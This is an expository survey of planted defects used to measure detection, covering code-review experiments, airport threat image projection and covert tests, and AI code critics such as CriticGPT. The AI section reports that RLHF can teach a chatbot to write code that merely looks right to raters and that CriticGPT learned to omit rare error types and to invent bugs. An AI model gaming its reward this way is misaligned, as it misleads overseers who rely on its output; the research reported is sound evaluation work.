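Other researchers have had mixed results with scenarios. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, cite two studies in which scenarios beat checklists and two others in which explicit strategies brought no clear benefit. They add that reviewers seem to prefer checklists, which matters if a company wants its staff to keep using the method.

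### Do reviewers need to meet?

Fagan's process included a meeting, partly in the hope that a group would notice things its members had missed. Porter and Votta checked this by comparing each team's joint list with its members' earlier lists. In meetings, the professionals found new defects amounting to 5.0% of the known total but lost 6.7%, which a member had found but the team left off the joint list. The students gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. The net effect was close to zero for the professionals and slightly negative for the students.

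Porter and Votta suggested that a reviewer may drop a correct finding because a colleague argues against it or because the reviewer forgets the reasoning behind it. The teams in the study met within a day or two of reading. In industry the gap was usually a week or two, so reviewers there could lose more findings.

If meetings add almost nothing, a team finds more defects than any one member mainly because its members find different ones. Porter and Votta designed the scenarios with this in mind, expecting reviewers with different tasks to find fewer of the same defects than reviewers who all look for the same things.

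### A vulnerability in a proposed change

Experiments on modern code review are usually smaller in scope. Each reviewer reads one code change online, with one or two seeded bugs in it, and there are enough reviewers to compare groups.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) investigates why developers overlook improper input validation, a common security flaw in which a program uses what a user types without checking it. The team wrote about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays and made two versions, each with a flaw visible in the code that reviewers saw. One version put the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type something that altered the command. Textbooks describe this flaw, called SQL injection, in detail. The other version accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could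 gain by entering a negative one.

Braz and colleagues' invitation told developers that the study was about improving code review and didn't mention security. Of the 146 developers who completed it, 80 reviewed code with a SQL injection and 66 reviewed code with an unchecked number. In the first group 52 developers (65%) found the flaw, but in the second only 14 (21%) did, although the two flaws have the same cause and a similar repair. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the detection rate was about three times as high.

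Recall for "input validation flaws" would thus depend mostly on which of the two flaws a tester chose. People who had found the SQL injection often said it was common and easy to notice, and some had met it in their own work. Developers evidently recognise familiar patterns more often than they work out how an attacker might abuse a piece of code. A test made of textbook flaws would therefore greatly overestimate their ability to find flaws without a familiar pattern.

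The team also told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. These 13 must have known what SQL injection looks like but not been looking for it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only 7 found it on the second look.

No group reread the code without the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. But the code change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found on the first reading, and nobody who had missed it found it on the second. This is modest evidence that the warning made the difference, though the warning also directed attention away from ordinary bugs.

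The ordinary bug was included to check whether participants were making an effort, but eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. When a test contains two errors, finding one may lead the reviewer to stop looking for the other.

*Less is More* (Braz and others, 2022) compared ordinary code reviews with reviews in which reviewers were told to look for security problems. Some of the reviewers who were told this also got a security checklist. The instruction alone greatly improved detection. The checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the change under review.

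### Other influences on the reviewer

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also tested checklists, with 70 developers who each reviewed three changes. One group had no aid, another had a checklist, and the third had software that led them through the checklist step by step. The guided version helped with the small change and the plain one helped with one of the two larger changes, but the team found no strong relationship between guidance and performance. More than 70% of the participants didn't regularly review code, and scores were low in all three groups. Low scores leave little room for one method to beat another, so this is weaker evidence against checklists than the security experiment or the two with requirements documents.

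Comments from earlier reviewers may help more. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which Spadini and colleagues asked 85 people, 57 of them practitioners, to review a Java change. Only some of them could see existing review comments, which helped them find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. This resembles the effect of Braz's warning, which also drew reviewers' attention to a kind of problem.

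The order of the files matters too. Earlier studies, reviewed in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), show that files near the top of a change get more attention, but a file may attract comments because it is important or badly written. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues separated position from these factors by giving every participant the same five-file change, seeded with two unrelated bugs, in one of two orders. Half saw the file with one bug first and the file with the other bug last, and the rest saw the reverse. Position made no clear difference for one bug, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last.

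*The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues (2006) in which reviewers tended to scan the whole program before studying individual lines. Those who scanned too briefly took longer to find the defects. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 with more people and also found that scanning was related to the time taken to find a defect.

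### Experiments and everyday review

Most of what reviewers report in practice differs from what these experiments seed. *Does Order Matter?* cites a study in which 75% of the defects found in code review made a program harder to maintain without making it behave wrongly. A reviewer in Braz's experiment could have made several good suggestions about maintainability and scored nothing. Testers could also seed poor structure or confusing names, but reviewers disagree about these more than about a wrong calculation, so the answer key would be harder to defend.

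Researchers can also study reviewers on real projects, where the mix of defects is realistic but the total is unknown. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, compared several inspection methods while professional developers built a commercial product. The researchers had to keep the cost and risk to the project low, a constraint that experiments on made-up programs don't have.

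According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Porter's group concluded that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, and that changing the process had a negligible effect. Experiments with known defects only partly support this. In Basili and Selby's study, the eight most expert professionals found an average of 5.0 defects per program, against 4.2 for the intermediate group and 3.9 for the juniors. Braz and colleagues found that developers who reviewed code more often were more likely to spot the vulnerability. But years of professional experience explained less than 5% of the variation in Basili and Selby's scores, so a manager can't reliably pick the best reviewer by seniority.

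## What happens when fictitious threats are inserted into live screening?

Many airports use software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of bags that screeners read during their everyday work, and records whether the screener reports each one. Screeners usually find 80% to 90% of these fictitious threats. They find fewer of the real objects that undercover testers carry to the checkpoint, and in one set of American tests in 2015 they found only 3 out of 70.

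The technique is called threat image projection, or TIP. Screeners encounter planted threats during their regular work for as long as the airport uses the software, whereas the referees and programmers in the earlier experiments reviewed only a few altered works. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Donald Broadbent, a psychologist who in 1964 discussed similar suggestions for people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods.

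### From a picture library to a score

TIP starts with a library of X-ray images of threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each. About 600 images in each showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each item appeared from four angles, because a weapon can be much harder to recognise from one angle than another.

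When a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software occasionally merges a randomly chosen picture of a threat, such as a gun, into the image of the bag at a random position. It does this for 1% to 4% of bags at most airports, and for about 2.9% at the one Buser and colleagues studied. The screener sees what looks like a bag with a threat in it and should press a button.

If the screener presses the button in time, the system records a hit and immediately shows a message that the threat was fictitious. The screener then has to check the bag again without the picture, since it might also contain a real threat. If the screener doesn't press the button, the system reports that they missed a planted threat. If the screener presses it when the software has planted nothing, the system indicates this, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

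The screener's score is the hit rate, which is recall under another name. Airports and authorities often add it up over six months.

Screeners of hold baggage, the suitcases that travel beneath the cabin, often sit where they can't see the passengers or their luggage, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist. A cabin screener sits beside the machine and would notice a bag on the screen that wasn't on the belt. The software can also show hold baggage screeners harmless fictitious bags, which serve as clean copies and measure how often a screener raises a false alarm.

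As a result, cabin TIP produces a hit rate but no usable false-alarm rate. If a screener stops a bag because it holds a real knife, the system logs an alarm without a planted threat, as it would for a mistake. Many other such alarms are for bottles of liquid or laptops the passenger should have taken out.

The missing rate matters because a screener can raise their hit rate just by stopping more bags. Psychologists separate skill from this readiness to raise an alarm with a measure called d′ (d-prime). It converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, written *z*, and takes the difference:

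d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

A screener who finds 90% of threats and stops 10% of harmless bags has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. One who finds 80% and stops 4.3% has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.72, which is also 2.56. Both are equally good at telling threats from harmless objects, but the first would look better if we compared only their hit rates.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that individual cabin screeners stopped between 0% and 19% of the bags in which the software had planted nothing. Some of those bags contained real prohibited items, but screeners also varied a lot with hold baggage, where false alarms could be measured.

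### What the rules require

Many countries require TIP. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the basic rules, and its current version dates from 1 January 2026. The regulation has a section on TIP equipment, but the European Commission puts sensitive details of aviation security in a separate, unpublished decision. According to Buser and colleagues, TIP is one of several measures that a national security plan can include to make sure that screeners detect threats, along with searching a fixed percentage of bags by hand.

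TIP scores can affect a screener's job. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

A screener with a good TIP score must still pass a separate test to keep their certificate. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required everyone who operates X-ray equipment to pass a standardised image test for a first certificate and for each renewal. The images must vary in difficulty and cover every relevant category of prohibited item. Unlike TIP, a standardised test can give everyone comparable images, but screeners know they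 are being tested.

The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016, updated March 2025) gives the library of threat images approved for use on British aviation screening equipment.

### Keeping threats from being too rare

TIP is meant to help screeners as well as measure their performance. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in passengers' bags, and people tend to miss things they seldom find, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

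In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The task was the same each time, so recall depended heavily on how many tools the experimenters had put in.

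One objection was that people who press "no" hundreds of times in a row may press it by reflex even when a target is present. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with more complicated pictures, resembling baggage, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Reflex therefore explains only some of the effect. People also seem to demand more evidence before answering "yes" when they expect the answer to be "no".

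Professionals show the prevalence effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues had 125 American screeners search five blocks of simulated bags at the end of their training. In the first three blocks and the fifth, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right.

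The screeners found more threats in the fourth block than in the first three, and they still did better in the fifth, when threats were as rare as in the first three. A short burst of frequent threats with feedback may therefore help for a while afterwards. At least part of the improvement came from screeners answering "yes" more readily, which would also mean more unnecessary searches. The test was part of the new screeners' final evaluation, so they had good reason to concentrate, and a tired officer at a checkpoint may do worse.

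Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied the question in a hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily reading. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

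These were real cancers and only their place in the day's work was artificial, which removes the worry that a planted target might look different from a natural one. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the special session knew they were in a study and no patient was waiting for the result. The sample was also small. Missing 15 of 50 cancers gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 45% for the miss rate, though the whole interval is above 12%.

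A test in which half of the items are flawed can therefore overstate the recall a reviewer will have where flaws are rare. Prevalence affects the precision of a reviewer's flags by simple arithmetic, as the first section showed, but here it also changed recall. A radiologist with 88% recall in such a test would have had 70% in the clinic.

TIP is supposed to counter the prevalence effect by making threats more common. At a rate of 2.9%, a screener sees a planted threat about once every 34 bags, while without TIP they might not see a bomb for years. But 2.9% is still low. In the first experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of the tools at 1% prevalence and 16% at 10%, and most airports' TIP rates are near the bottom of that range. TIP therefore probably weakens the prevalence effect without removing it. Planting more threats would help further, but the screener has to look twice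 at each bag with a planted threat, which slows the queue.

The feedback may be as useful as the extra threats. Buser and colleagues cite Cutler and Paddock (2009), *Use of Threat Image Projection (TIP) to enhance security performance*, among others, for the view that feedback motivates screeners, who would otherwise hardly ever learn whether they had done well. This is plausible, but the evidence above comes from laboratories, a training course and a hospital. None of these experiments compared how many real weapons the same checkpoint found with TIP on and off.

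### How many pictures make a fair score?

TIP scores can send a screener back to training, so they need to reflect skill rather than luck. This is difficult because each screener gets different pictures in different bags. One might get a pistol lying flat in an almost empty bag, and another a bomb hidden behind a laptop and a tangle of cables.

Testers express the problem as reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them. With a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation is real and 30% is noise. The usual minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8, ideally 0.9, for scores that have consequences for the person.

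Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's hit rate on even days with their hit rate on odd days. Across 333 cabin screeners and seven months of data, the correlation was only 0.33. Splitting the data lowers the correlation because each half contains only half of the pictures. Correcting for this gives a reliability of about 0.5 for the full seven months, still well below the minimum. Correlations between consecutive months were somewhat higher, up to 0.58.

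The same calculation for 74 hold-baggage screeners gave a correlation of 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. Hofer and Schwaninger offered two explanations for why these correlations were higher than those for cabin screeners. Nearly all the cabin screeners had very high hit rates, so there was little real variation between them to measure, while the hold-baggage pictures were harder. The hold-baggage system also always showed each bomb in the same bag and position, so each picture was equally difficult for everyone.

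Buser and colleagues had far more data, 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 cabin screeners over four years. They split each screener's planted threats into two random halves, correlated the hit rates and repeated this 10,000 times. Reliability rose with the number of pictures almost exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

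*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the first half-year, for example, 93 pictures gave a reliability of 0.7. Reaching 0.8 required a test 1.7 times as long, or 159 pictures. The table shows how many pictures a screener needed at the beginning and end of the four years. The figures in brackets are the share of screeners who had seen fewer than that.

| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year | Average of all eight |
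|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 (16%) | 189 (53%) | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 (25%) | 324 (82%) | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 (52%) | 728 (100%) | 481 |

The average screener saw 345 planted threats in six months, enough for a reliability of 0.8 in most periods but not 0.9. When 2.9% of bags contain a planted threat, a screener has to look at about 7,400 bags to see 214 of them. By the last half-year, more than four out of five screeners had seen too few planted threats for their scores to be fairly used against them.

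The number of pictures needed doubled because the screeners' scores rose. Once almost everyone finds more than 90% of the planted threats, the differences between people become small compared with chance variation. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year, but an average screener who stayed for all four years would have seen about 2,760 pictures, and so would have seen most of the items several times.

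One proposal is for airports to replace the easiest fictitious threat images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. The scores would then better distinguish good screeners from weak ones. But everyone's hit rate would fall even if no one got worse, so an airport couldn't compare its new scores with the old ones.

TIP is more useful for studying working conditions than for judging one person, because pooling many screeners' results avoids most of the noise. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of checkpoint TIP data that found detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position after about 20 minutes.

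### Do the planted threats look real?

If screeners can recognise a planted threat because it looks fake, the score measures how well they spot bad picture editing. They might start looking for editing mistakes instead of weapons. Planted errors in text and code can also look planted, which a later section covers.

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 24% contained a visible mistake. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as a bomb inside the solid heel of a shoe. In others, it lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. The screeners also rated 26% as unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. In all, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems.

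Most of the flawed images showed trays of loose items like jackets, wallets and keys, and 65% of the tray images were flawed. Only 8% of the images of bags and suitcases were, probably because an extra object is less conspicuous in a full bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that TIP still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic.

A rating doesn't show whether the mistakes help anyone find the threat. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed the 600 images to 83 other screeners and measured which threats they missed. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because screeners notice the impossible overlap only after noticing the threat. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, since an object that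 points a different way from its neighbours stands out. But these occurred in about one image in six, and the team estimated that removing them would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Simple bags inflated the scores much more. Without the images of sparsely filled bags and trays, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Real attackers would presumably hide a weapon in a full bag, but the software chooses bags at random. The ordinary TIP score therefore overstates how many of their weapons a screener would find, and would do so even if the threat images were flawless. For this reason, Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend that the software choose fuller bags more often.

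### Covert tests

In a covert test, someone tries to get a real prohibited item or a mock weapon through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with almost 1,200 such tests at their airport, counting only tests with the item in baggage and only the screeners at the X-ray machine. The screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for the planted pictures.

Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the item were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP hit rate. If the average screener finds 79% of items, a screener one standard deviation above average would find roughly 85%, and a screener one standard deviation below would find 72%. The TIP score therefore gives some indication of skill with real objects, though a weaker one than an employer might want. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier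 study by Mitroff and colleagues (2017), which found a modest correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one data set and none in another.

The difficulty of the covert test affected detection much more than the screener's score did. The airport's quality-control team rated the difficulty of each test, and the odds of finding the item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. The overall detection rate of 79% therefore depends heavily on how many hard tests the team chose to run.

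This helps to explain the far worse results in the United States. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of 96%. In one test, an investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, lost his post. In November 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in a new round of tests. This may be an improvement, but the two rounds may not have been equally hard. The department classifies the detailed results, so both figures come from journalists' sources.

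Sampling error can't explain the 2015 result, since 3 detections in 70 tests give a 95% interval of only about 1% to 12%. But the investigators knew the procedures and were looking for weaknesses, so the 96% failure rate measures how well the checkpoints resisted skilled opponents, not how often ordinary passengers with guns got through. American screeners found more than 2,600 guns in carry-on bags in 2015, mostly from people who said they had forgotten about them, but the number they missed is unknown.

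TIP also could not have tested whether staff would find the fake bomb on the investigator's back, because it covers only the reading of X-ray images. Covert tests can include the body scanner, the pat-down and the hand search, and can show whether staff act properly after finding something. But they are slow and expensive. Buser and colleagues had an average of 2.5 covert tests per screener, compared with 1,072 planted images, and a screener with two covert tests can only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

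| | Threat image projection | Covert test |
|---|---|---|
| What the screener meets | A picture merged into an X-ray image | An object in a bag or on a person |
| Steps tested | Reading the image | The whole checkpoint |
| Results per screener in Buser and colleagues' study | 1,072 | 2.5 |
| Main reason the score may mislead | Random bags are easier than an attacker's | Testers choose the difficulty |
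| False alarms | Measurable only with complete fictitious bags | Not measured |

Buser and colleagues therefore advise against replacing covert tests with TIP, even though scores on the two are related. They also warn that after thousands of planted threats and no real ones, a screener who stops a bag and reads that nothing was planted in it may assume the bag is safe, even though any gun in it would be real. Regular covert tests give screeners a reason to keep looking after that message appears.

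## How are planted bugs used to train and score AI critics of code?

AI developers use planted bugs to train and score critics of code. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024. OpenAI paid people to insert subtle bugs into programs and rank critiques of the altered code, and it trained a model on their rankings. The critic caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. AI code reviewers from 2025 and 2026 handle much larger programs, and several newer tests use real bugs.

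### Who grades the critic?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers pay people to compare and rate several answers to the same request. The developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook bugs, the reward model gives high scores to programs that merely look right, and the chatbot learns to write more of them.

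An AI critic could list a program's faults for the rater, but someone has to judge the critic too, and a rater who missed a bug may be unable to tell whether the critic is right about it. Planting a bug gives the rater at least one known fault that a good critique should mention, as in tests of referees.

### Misleading summaries

OpenAI first tried this with summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human critiques of short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The team then asked paid labelers to find as many faults in a summary as they could. Labelers who also saw eight critiques written by the model found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone.

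However, people who see eight suggestions may accept some wrong ones, which would also raise the count. The team therefore asked labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice. Some contradicted a hard-to-find passage, and others omitted an important detail. Each writer recorded the flaw and later checked whether other labelers had reported it.

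Labelers working alone reported the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those helped by the AI critic reported it 45% of the time, with a standard error of about 5 points on each figure. Precision barely changed, as the writers judged 73% of the unaided labelers' criticisms valid and 71% of the aided labelers'. The number of valid criticisms per misleading summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The critic therefore helped people find real faults, though they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

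Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws only in the test. They trained their models on critiques of ordinary, mostly model-written summaries.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and made planted errors the main training material. The people who planted them were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. By their own account, they had a median of five years' experience with Python, a programming language. The method had five steps:

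1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert one or more subtle bugs. OpenAI calls this tampering.
2. The contractor describes each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor runs an existing AI critic on the program and checks that it misses each bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic finds the bug every time, the contractor should insert a trickier one.
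4. The same contractor ranks three critiques written by models and one made from their own description of the bug.
5. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the rankings, and then trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

In one example, a function should return several separate empty lists. The tampered version returns the same list several times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The program runs, and its output looks right until someone changes a list.

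The check in step 3 can let through bugs that the critic usually finds. If a critic finds a bug with probability *p* on each attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − *p*³, so a bug that the critic finds 80% of the time would still pass about half the time. OpenAI also didn't strictly enforce the check. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers. They updated the critic used in the check twice while collecting the data.

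The researchers had several reasons for planting bugs rather than relying only on ChatGPT's natural errors. Many ordinary answers have no serious bug, so the critic learns little from critiquing them. Raters also struggle to verify obscure claims or notice what a critique has missed, and they may fall back on judging its style. A rater who has just planted a bug can quickly see which critiques found it.

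### Finding more bugs without inventing them

The team's main measure was critique-bug inclusion, which is whether a critique points out a particular bug specified in advance. Raters scored this from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). This amounts to human-judged recall on the known bugs. The raters also scored whether a critique missed any other severe problem, contained a nitpick, or described a fake problem, which the team calls a hallucinated bug.

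A critic can improve its critique-bug inclusion just by reporting more problems. The researchers found that models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

They controlled this trade-off with a method called Force Sampling Beam Search. Each comment in a critique starts by quoting a piece of the program, so the software can make the critic continue by forcing it to open another quotation. The critic writes four versions, and the software keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends each of these in four ways, keeps the best two again, and continues for four rounds. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques, and the software picks the one with the highest value of

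reward model's score + *λ* × number of quoted passages.

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also invent more. OpenAI could change *λ* without retraining the critic. At the usual setting, critiques contained four quoted passages on average. The team didn't know which setting would help raters most, and to find out, they would have had to train a separate chatbot with each one.

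### Results on planted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of programs. One contained tampered programs kept out of training. The other contained programs with natural errors, which ChatGPT had written and a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear fault. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to catch, which is unsurprising because the set could include only bugs that a rater had already caught.

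On the planted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the Python libraries and some bugs were hard. The researchers also thought some other people could surely beat the models.

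If anything, the three-attempt check should have favoured the humans, because it removed bugs that a model found every time. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the critic found bugs the humans missed.

On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons. The published 69% interval is 60.5% to 65.1%, and a 95% interval would be roughly 58% to 67%. Raters also considered accuracy, brevity and style, so their preferences don't measure recall alone.

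Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique and edited it also did better than contractors working alone, and raters preferred their critiques 60.4% of the time. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. Contractor and critic together covered about as many problems as the critic alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The difference may be partly because the critic picked out worse answers and partly because raters trusted its criticism too readily.

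### Why planting helped the training

Raters agreed most on whether a critique mentioned a known bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better, but agreed much more when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description. The reward model learns from these rankings, so it learns less when they are inconsistent.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on rankings for unmodified programs. These critics did much worse on planted bugs, as expected, but also on natural ones. This is the paper's best evidence that training on planted bugs helps critics with natural ones, though it is weaker than the main results because GPT-4, rather than people, did the scoring. The team suspected that disagreement between raters caused the worse performance but didn't test this separately.

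### What CriticGPT did badly

Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. The researchers say it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Training encouraged this, because a comment on the planted bug helped a critique's ranking, while a comment on another kind of fault might look like a nitpick or make the critique too long. On natural bugs, this version sometimes covered fewer problems than ChatGPT. Adding the search recovered much of the loss.

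Critics also gave no significant help with hard programming competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions, only one of which passed the tests, without running any code. The problems were so hard that OpenAI had to generate many ChatGPT answers to get a correct one, while the critic had one attempt at each solution and couldn't spot the bugs. The team used an early critic without the search, so the finished version might have done better. Choosing between two solutions is closer to what OpenAI needed, because a rater's main job is to pick the better answer.

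CriticGPT still invented bugs, at a rate the researchers call quite high even after their improvements. In one sample critique, it reviewed a ChatGPT program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this real security flaw but overstated other problems, such as the program opening files only for reading.

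The team also checked whether tampered programs had telltale signs other than the bugs. They trained classifiers to tell tampered programs from untampered ones. Small classifiers struggled, so there were probably no obvious signs. Larger classifiers did better, but they could have done so by finding the bugs, which isn't cheating. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

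These results are for short programs from early 2024. McAleese and colleagues didn't test bugs spread over many lines or files, and they wrote that their planted bugs were quite different from the errors models naturally make.

### OpenAI's later reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., December 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which the post describes as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read a whole project and run its code, while most earlier attempts had access only to the proposed change.

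The priorities had changed too. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The reviewer should report a finding only if

*P*(correct) × time saved − time to check − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is above zero. For example, suppose a real bug would cost 60 minutes later, checking the claim takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 10. The claim is then worth reporting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If false alarms cost 60 minutes, because programmers start ignoring the reviewer, it needs a 54% chance. A critic that raters reward for mentioning a planted bug has much less reason to be cautious.

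OpenAI tested this reviewer on real code. People judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and the team measured its recall on known issues from OpenAI's own code. Those known issues came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so they leave out bugs that the earlier reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that new findings in the second test need further human checking.

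Once the reviewer was in use, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This rate is only a rough guide to precision, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one. It does not cover the bugs the reviewer missed.

### Models that plant bugs for themselves

The CriticGPT team suggested that a model could plant the bugs, since these might be closer to the mistakes models really make. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Meta, later tried something similar for code repair. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, they trained one model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to fix them.

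When the model plants a bug, it also weakens the project's tests so that they no longer catch it. Software then confirms that the bug makes some of the original tests fail and that every changed file contributes to the failure. In its other role, the model receives the original tests' requirements and must repair the program.

The reward for planting a bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed. A bug that fails the checks gets a reward of −1, and one that is always or never repaired gets −0.8. Any other bug gets 1 − 1.8*s*, which is 0.55 if a quarter of the attempts succeed and −0.35 if three quarters do. The reward is therefore highest for bugs that the model repairs only rarely.

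Given simple instructions, the model planted superficial one-line bugs that taught it little. It learned more when the researchers told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements. They also reused its failed repairs as new bugs, which are natural errors because the model made them while trying to fix the program. The training raised the model's scores by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two sets of real software problems, and the model did better than when it was trained on problems described by people.

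A model that trains on bugs it invents can drift toward unrealistic ones. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained a smaller model in a similar way on single functions. As it learned, it planted harder bugs and got better at fixing them. Its repair rate on bugs made by people rose at first, then fell. The tests checked whether a program was broken, but not whether a person would have made that error.

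The researchers then gave the model 900 reference bugs from people and language models, rewarded it for planting similar ones, and mixed the reference bugs into its repair practice. Its average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, compared with 25.8% for the untrained model. A reference set of only 50 bugs also helped.

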